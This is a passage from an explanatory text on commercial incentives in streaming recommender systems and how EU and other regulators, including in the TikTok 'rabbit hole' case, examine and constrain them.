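The proxies discussed so far measure what people watch and hear, but services also have commercial reasons to show one item instead of another. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) sort the possible aims of a platform's recommendations into 16 categories. One, used as a benchmark, is to give the advice an independent adviser would give. The other 15 may lead a platform to depart from that advice.

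| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value | Earning from other companies' transactions; selling its own offers; extracting more from users; selling recommendations to sponsors; creating space for advertising; learning users' preferences |
| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on its wider services; protecting its position as a gateway |
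| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; public welfare; integrity and safety |

Netflix's engineers treat engagement and retention as stand-ins for satisfaction. Optimising for them is different from giving independent advice, because an independent adviser would sometimes tell a member to cancel.

A companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), writes a simple version of a ranking rule as

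score = v − α × price

where v is the estimated value of the item to the user. If α is 1, the ranking maximises what the user gains after paying. If α is 0, it ignores price. Streaming subscribers pay nothing extra per song or film, so price drops out, but a service could rank by a similar rule:

score = v + β × m

where m is what the service earns or saves when someone plays the item and β is the weight on that money. The main commercial disputes about streaming are over whether β is above zero, and for which items.

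### Discovery Mode

Spotify openly sells a place in the ranking through Discovery Mode. A label or artist chooses songs to enrol, and Spotify makes them more likely to appear in settings such as radio and autoplay. Spotify charges no upfront fee but keeps 30 per cent of the recording royalties from plays in those settings. Other plays of the same songs earn the full rate. This arrangement is closest to a sponsored recommendation in Franck and Peitz's classification.

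Suppose a song earns $100 a month from radio and autoplay. If the artist enrols it and nothing else changes, it earns $70. Radio and autoplay plays have to rise by 43 per cent for the artist to break even, or by less if some new listeners later play the song from their own libraries.

That calculation assumes that other artists do nothing. If every similar song enrols, none gains an advantage over the others, and each earns $70 instead of $100. An artist who then withdraws may lose plays to those who remain. Franck and Peitz stress in their companion paper that whether a ranking practice appears harmful can depend on whether the comparison holds the market fixed or lets businesses respond. An experiment that enrolled a few random songs would measure the benefit to one artist but not the loss to all of them when every song enrols.

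The scheme could help listeners if an artist enrols a good song that the ranker has too little data to recommend, because it then works like exploration. But a label can also enrol a mediocre song that is cheap to promote, which could leave listeners worse off. Spotify could find out which is more common by comparing skips and saves for enrolled songs with those for the songs they displaced.

### Cheaper music for playlists

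Liz Pelly reported in Harper's and in the book *Mood Machine* (2025) that Spotify had an internal programme called Perfect Fit Content, under which production companies supplied background music on terms that were cheaper for Spotify. The music filled much of some playlists for moods and activities such as sleep and concentration, often under invented artist names. Former employees told Pelly that the company encouraged editors to use it. Spotify denied encouraging staff to add this music to playlists, and had earlier denied creating fake artists.

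A service could save money by moving plays to music that it pays less for. Suppose it pays out $70 of every $100 it earns, in proportion to plays. If a tenth of plays move to music at half the usual rate, and the service keeps the difference, it pays out $63 plus $3.50, or $66.50. Its margin rises from $30 to $33.50 without any new subscribers.

Cheap music could end up on a sleep playlist without a commercial motive. People rarely skip a quiet piano piece while falling asleep, so an editor or ranker that relied only on skips and completed plays might favour such music even if it cost the full rate.

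### What a place is worth

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, estimated the value of a place on Today's Top Hits, a Spotify playlist that then had 18.5 million followers. Because editors pick songs that are already rising, Aguiar and Waldfogel looked for abrupt changes in a song's streams when it joined or left the list. By their estimate, a place brought almost 20 million extra streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000 in royalties.

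The estimate is several years old and measures the benefit to one song's owners. If listeners would otherwise have played something else for the same three minutes, other artists lost most of those streams, and the playlist redistributed more income than it created. Control over placement therefore matters commercially even if a recommendation barely changes total listening.

Netflix titles also depend heavily on placement. In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, recommending a typical title to an average member roughly triples the chance that they play it. Netflix could use this to favour its own productions, which it can keep without renewing a licence and which rivals can't show. Franck and Peitz have a category for this too, but a count of titles is poor evidence of it. If Netflix productions made up a third of a catalogue and filled two thirds of the best positions, the cause could be favouritism,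 or more members might want to see them because they are newer and better advertised than the licensed titles. A better test would compare how Netflix places one of its productions and a licensed title that the ranker predicts the same member would enjoy equally.

### When revenue is part of the reward

Another paper from Kuaishou shows how money can enter a ranker without anyone setting a price on each item. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, multiply the ordinary ranking score:

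final score = ranking score × (c + a × w)ᵇ

Engineers set b, c and w. A reinforcement learning system chooses the value of a for each pair of user and author to increase the expected rewards from that pair over time. The system gets a reward of 1 each time the user clicks, watches properly, follows the author or sends a paid gift.

Suppose b, c and w are all 1, and one author's video has a ranking score of 0.50 while another author's has 0.60. If the system sets a to 0.3 for the first author and 0 for the second, the first video's score rises to 0.65 and it ranks above the second. The system may have learned that this viewer tends to follow authors like the first and eventually pays them.

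Gifts occur in about 0.01 per cent of examples, compared with 3 per cent for clicks, so the system also uses the more common actions to learn to predict gifts. Li and colleagues found that deeper relationships between users and authors were associated with higher platform revenue and more time in the app. They report that their system raised both user satisfaction and platform profits in live tests. But the paper counts profit as a measure of success, unlike Netflix's papers on rewards, so a version of the system that raised gifts from a few compulsive spenders could look like an improvement.

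### Telling a commercial weight from a learned preference

Suppose a cheaply licensed piano track keeps appearing above an ordinary one. One ranker might predict that 70 per cent of listeners will let the cheap track play and 75 per cent the ordinary one, then add 10 points to the cheap track for its lower royalty, so that it wins by 80 to 75. Another might add no bonus but have learned from past plays that 80 per cent of listeners let the cheap track run. Both produce the same playlist and the same final scores, so an outsider who sees only those cannot tell which ranker was used. For the same reason, either explanation could account for the differences between Spotify's and Apple Music's all-time charts.

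Franck and Peitz make the general point that differences in visibility do not show what caused them. The operator's records could show the cause if they include the following.

| Record | If there is a commercial weight | If the preference is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before and after business adjustments | The track moves up at the adjustment | The track is already on top |
| Displays around the date a cheaper licence began | A sudden rise | No change on that date |
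| Pairs of tracks with equal predicted appeal but different royalties | The cheaper one appears more often | Both appear about equally often |
| The same requests rerun with all royalties set equal | The track drops | The track stays where it was |

The feedback loop complicates these tests. A track that spends a year near the top because of a bonus collects many plays from half-asleep listeners who would have let any track play. The ranker trains on those plays and may raise its prediction for the track from 70 to 78 per cent. If the company then removes the bonus, the track still ranks above the ordinary one, and a rerun with equal royalties would wrongly suggest that the company had not favoured it. Plays from randomly chosen recommendations would give a better estimate of the track's appeal, as would a version of the ranker trained only on data from before the bonus.

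A commercial preference can also get into a system that has no royalty term. Suppose a company tests 20 rankers, none of which uses information about cost, and launches the one with the lowest royalty bill per hour of listening. Every test in the table would point to a learned preference. To find the commercial cause, an investigator would need the results for all 20 rankers and the memo explaining why the company chose that one.

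## What regulators have found and can demand

Launch memos and unpublished test results could show whether a company chose a pattern in its recommendations, but outsiders rarely see them. In the European Union, regulators can demand such records from the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act became fully applicable on 17 February 2024 (Busch, *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*). It governs services that carry other people's content and imposes several duties concerning recommender systems.

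### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 requires online platforms, except small companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others. An operator could comply by writing that watch time counts for more than likes, without giving any weights. Users would then learn much less than they could from X's published code.

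The stricter duties apply only to very large online platforms. DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (2026) explains that the Commission must designate any platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU as very large. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching a feature that could critically affect those risks (Article 34). The risks include harm to minors, public health and mental well-being. Platforms must reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Article 35).

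Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's tastes. That version could be a chronological feed or a list of what is popular nationally. The experiment on X's feed suggests that a chronological feed may still reflect earlier recommendations through the accounts that people follow.

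Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and explanations of how a recommender system works and how the platform tested it. Researchers can apply for internal data if a national regulator confirms that they are independent of commercial interests and need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as view counts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, partly for failing to do this.

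| Duty | Netflix | Spotify | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the main ranking parameters | No | Probably, for uploaded content | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No, while below the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a feed without profiling | No | No, while below the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Give researchers data | No | No, while below the threshold | Yes | Yes |

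### Why subscription streaming mostly escapes

Under the DSA, an online platform is a service that stores content at its users' request and distributes it to the public. Netflix chooses and licenses its own catalogue, so it falls outside this definition however many subscribers it has. The Act also limits its definition of a recommender system to one "used by an online platform", so Netflix's home page is excluded.

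The European Commission took a similar view of video on demand in an answer to the European Parliament. It wrote that a public broadcaster's service may not qualify as an online platform if it doesn't store and distribute users' content, and that adding a comments section would not change this. The same reasoning should apply to Netflix.

The distinction between curated catalogues and user-uploaded ones makes sense for content, because Netflix approves every title it carries and TikTok's staff can't watch every video. It makes less sense for ranking, because a proxy can diverge from user satisfaction in either kind of catalogue.

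Spotify is harder to classify because it offers licensed music alongside podcasts that creators upload. In its comments on the Act, Spotify (2022) called itself a "hybrid" platform and asked how the rules would apply. Spotify's *Information on monthly active recipients in the EU under the DSA* reports fewer than 45 million monthly recipients, "as defined by the DSA", for the six months to February 2024. It doesn't explain who counts as a recipient. Counting only the people who played uploaded podcasts would give a much lower number than counting every listener.

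The online shop Zalando similarly counted only the users of its marketplace for outside sellers, about 31 million of the shop's 83 million or so users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million, because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen outside sellers' products. Spotify logs every play, so it could probably separate the two groups. DSA Observatory argues that the court's interpretation should oblige the Commission to set a single method of counting. In November 2025 the court dismissed Amazon's challenge to designation itself (Global Freedom of Expression, 2026).

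### The case against TikTok

TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), and is well above the threshold. The Commission opened formal proceedings against it on 19 February 2024. The investigation has several parts, which have progressed at different speeds, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*.

| Date | Subject | Stage reached |
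|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
| December 2025 | Advertising transparency | Closed with binding commitments |
| February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | Protection of minors | Preliminary findings |
| November 2026 | "Rabbit hole" effect | Preliminary findings |

Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case, and the company can then examine the evidence and reply. The Commission can fine the company for the breach only if it later adopts a non-compliance decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the Commission had not adopted one in the TikTok case by 6 November. The Zentrum adds that the Commission could already order interim measures if users risked serious harm.

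The February findings concerned features that keep people watching. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the European Commission believed infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". It also considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The July findings were about privacy, and ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026) reports that TikTok had let adults view minors' accounts.

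The findings of 6 November concern the ranker more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release as saying the algorithm treats watching and liking such videos "as positive signs of interest". But a person with an eating disorder may watch a dieting video to the end because it distresses them.

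*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends like "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that these videos could seem harmless individually but do damage when shown repeatedly. Deleting individual videos would not fix this.

#### Risk assessment and mitigation

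The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or reduce it effectively. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains how both failures could show up in TikTok's own risk report for 2025. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being. However, it gives a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks" a single set of ratings, medium-high before safeguards and medium afterwards. The report contains little information about what TikTok recommends after someone watches a first video on a sensitive theme.

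TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, avoids showing a series of similar videos. The report doesn't state how much repetition dispersion allows. A rule against showing two weight-loss videos in a row, for example, would still allow 100 of them in a feed of 200. Isola also notes that TikTok supports its medium rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules, although dispersion deals with videos that don't break them. The removal figures therefore can't show whether dispersion works.

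Martin reports that the Commission found dispersion ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "Not Interested" stopped working after a while. The independent audit with cloned TikTok accounts had found the button somewhat more effective, but those accounts rejected unwanted topics more consistently than most people do.

#### What TikTok would have to change

The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The Zentrum and Bot Mutiny report that it also wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations.

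Removing viewing time would be a much larger change than improving a button. People watch every video for some time, but they rarely state a preference, as Kuaishou found with its questionnaires. If TikTok relied on likes instead, it would learn little about people who never press the button, and people can like videos that make them feel worse. The change should reduce the influence of involuntary attention on the feed, but TikTok would still need a reliable way to learn what people want.

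TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over their content. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, doesn't publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion. The Zentrum puts the maximum at about €10 billion.

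### Proving a breach when nobody designed the pattern

The Commission hasn't alleged that anyone at TikTok wanted to fill feeds with sad videos. The legal test for an effect that nobody designed could be what the operator intended, what it could have foreseen, or how carefully it looked for such effects.

| Standard | What a regulator must show | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
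| Intention | The operator wanted the effect | Launch memos, internal targets | Emergent behaviour usually escapes |
| Foreseeability | A competent operator would have expected it | Earlier research, complaints, staff warnings | Many effects look predictable afterwards |
| Diligence | The operator didn't investigate or respond carefully enough | Test plans, risk reports, monitoring data | A company can do a lot of paperwork and learn little |

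The DSA relies mainly on foreseeability and diligence. Article 34 requires platforms to assess risks "diligently", including "actual or foreseeable" harm to well-being. The risks can come from a system's design, its functioning or the way people use it, so an operator can't defend itself by proving that the pattern was emergent. The operator's state of mind matters more for fines, which the Commission can impose for such a breach only if it was intentional or negligent.

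The Commission can establish that the pattern exists by observing recommendations. Martin reports that the Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. It also obtained internal documents and data. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is reasonable, since a regulator can measure repetition without knowing which part of the model causes it. But officials keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which also prevents independent researchers from checking the methods.

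The regulator can then look at what the company measured. Suppose a group of vulnerable users sees 60 weight-loss videos in every 200 without dispersion and 50 with it. If the company never measured this, the regulator has evidence of a poor risk assessment. If the company measured it and left dispersion unchanged, the regulator has evidence of poor mitigation. If dispersion had cut the number from 60 to 5, the same test would give the company a good defence.

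A careful operator also has to look beyond averages. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 1 per cent of most people's feeds but 30 per cent of the feeds of one user in a thousand. The average share is 1.03 per cent, which would look normal on a dashboard. Yet about 170,000 of TikTok's 170 million EU users would have feeds with 30 per cent weight-loss videos.

A diligence standard gives companies a reason to run such tests, whereas a law that punished them only for harm they knew about would make it safer not to look. A diligent operator doesn't have to predict every pattern. Spotify didn't need to foresee that autoplay would increase plays of Galaxie 500's "Strange", because a list of the songs whose plays rose most after the change would probably have revealed it within weeks. Spotify had no legal duty to make that list, and a band's unexpected hit isn't a systemic risk, but the same method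 works for more serious effects.

The standard is harder to apply when experts disagree about what counts as harm. The law can require TikTok to measure how often people see sad videos, but someone still has to decide how often is too often. Some grieving people find such videos comforting.

EU law has traditionally protected platforms from liability for users' content that they don't know is illegal. Lexgo reports a ruling by the EU's top court that makes online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms. Horion, a lawyer it quotes, sees the platforms' protection eroding and expects consequences for businesses that depend on engagement. Liability for content isn't at issue in the rabbit-hole case, because the videos were legal.

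### Lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 34, so pressure on operators comes largely from lawsuits and congressional inquiries. TikTok recently reached a settlement in Alabama, which EU officials told reporters "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case.

In August 2026, American senators questioned TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg showed that he was in a control group, about 10 per cent of users, from which TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

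A control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, and a European regulator would want to see the results. Such a test is also evidence that the company foresaw the risk, but in an American lawsuit over a death, the family would generally have to show that the feed caused it. A comparison between groups can show that a safeguard reduces harm on average, but not what would have happened to one person. If test records mainly expose companies to lawsuits, companies may run fewer tests. The DSA discourages this by treating a lack of testing as a possible breach.

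### Proposals that would reach streaming

On 11 November 2026, five days after the TikTok findings, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that its ban on deceptive design would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to online platforms. That would include Netflix and Spotify. The ban would cover designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so a regulator would not have to prove intent. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

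The proposal also includes an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Isola gives autoplay and infinite scroll as examples. Turning off autoplay on a streaming service would stop the next episode from starting automatically, but the ranker would still choose titles in the same way. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, coherence and capacity to protect people. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. If it becomes law, companies would have 12 months before the rules applied.

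Another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. A lot depends on the word "solely". A platform could calculate

score = 0.99 × predicted engagement + 0.01 × stated preference

and argue that it complies, although the ranking would hardly change. A useful rule would need to test how much stated preferences affect what children see.

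### Favouring a company's own products

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition. Article 6(5) forbids companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Act covers a fixed list of services, which includes video-sharing platforms and social networks but not subscription streaming. The Commission has designated YouTube and TikTok but not Netflix or Spotify, so Netflix can promote its own series without breaking this rule.

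Franck and Peitz stress that the DMA doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such. But it does prohibit gatekeepers from circumventing their obligations, which they can do through the design of a recommender system. For example, a gatekeeper that must give users a choice could break the law by using recommendations to steer them away from it.

The ban on self-preferencing doesn't require proof of a motive, which helps when a regulator can't tell why a ranker favours something. But a high position doesn't prove unfair treatment, because users may prefer the gatekeeper's product. The feedback loop makes proof harder still. If the gatekeeper's videos were promoted in the past, a ranker that learns from the resulting plays may favour them even if it has no term for ownership.

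### Rules about prominence

Cultural policy applies to Netflix more directly. CERRE (2026) notes that most rules in the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive apply to providers with editorial responsibility, the feature that keeps Netflix outside the DSA's platform rules. On-demand services must devote at least 30 per cent of their catalogues to European works and give those works prominence. EU countries can also require prominence for services of general interest, such as public broadcasters' apps on a smart television.

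A regulator can check the catalogue quota by counting titles. Under the Commission's guidelines, a film or a season of a series counts as one title. Prominence is much less definite. The directive suggests methods such as a dedicated section, a search filter or a minimum share of European titles in banners, but sets no share for personalised recommendations. The Commission planned to review the directive in 2026 and published a report on related DSA rules to inform the review (European Commission, 2025).

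Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, set conditions on how services present Canadian programmes and make them discoverable. The CRTC can't order a service to use a specific algorithm or source code, so it has to specify results and let the company decide how to achieve them. Quebec's discoverability law, introduced as Bill 109 in 2025, allows the provincial government to set requirements for how much original French-language content a service offers and how easily people can find it.

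These results are hard to verify because every member sees a different page. Suppose a rule requires 20 per cent of recommended titles to be in French. A service could meet it on average by giving half its members pages with 40 per cent French titles and the other half none. This would fail if the rule's aim is to introduce new people to French culture. Requiring 20 per cent on every page would prevent this, but it would also apply to members who don't understand French.

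Position also matters. A page of 40 rows with 75 titles each has 3,000 places, so 30 per cent of them would fill 12 rows. A service could put all 12 at the bottom, where few members would see them. A better measure would weight each place by the chance that someone looks at it.

To check compliance, a regulator could ask the service for a random sample of the pages it showed to members. About 2,400 pages would be enough to estimate, to within two percentage points, what share of pages comply. Test accounts are a poor substitute because they lack real members' histories. Volunteers could send in screenshots for the regulator to compare with the company's records.

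Even accurate records of what members saw may not show whether the policy works. If a service shows a French film to people with no interest in it, most will ignore it. A ranker that treats ignored titles as unwanted may then lower the film's score for everyone, including people who would have enjoyed it. The service would have to keep forcing the film onto the page to meet its quota. It could avoid this by excluding compulsory placements from the training data or correcting for them. A regulator could check for this problem by comparing how often the ranker recommends French titles in unforced places before and after the rule takes effect.
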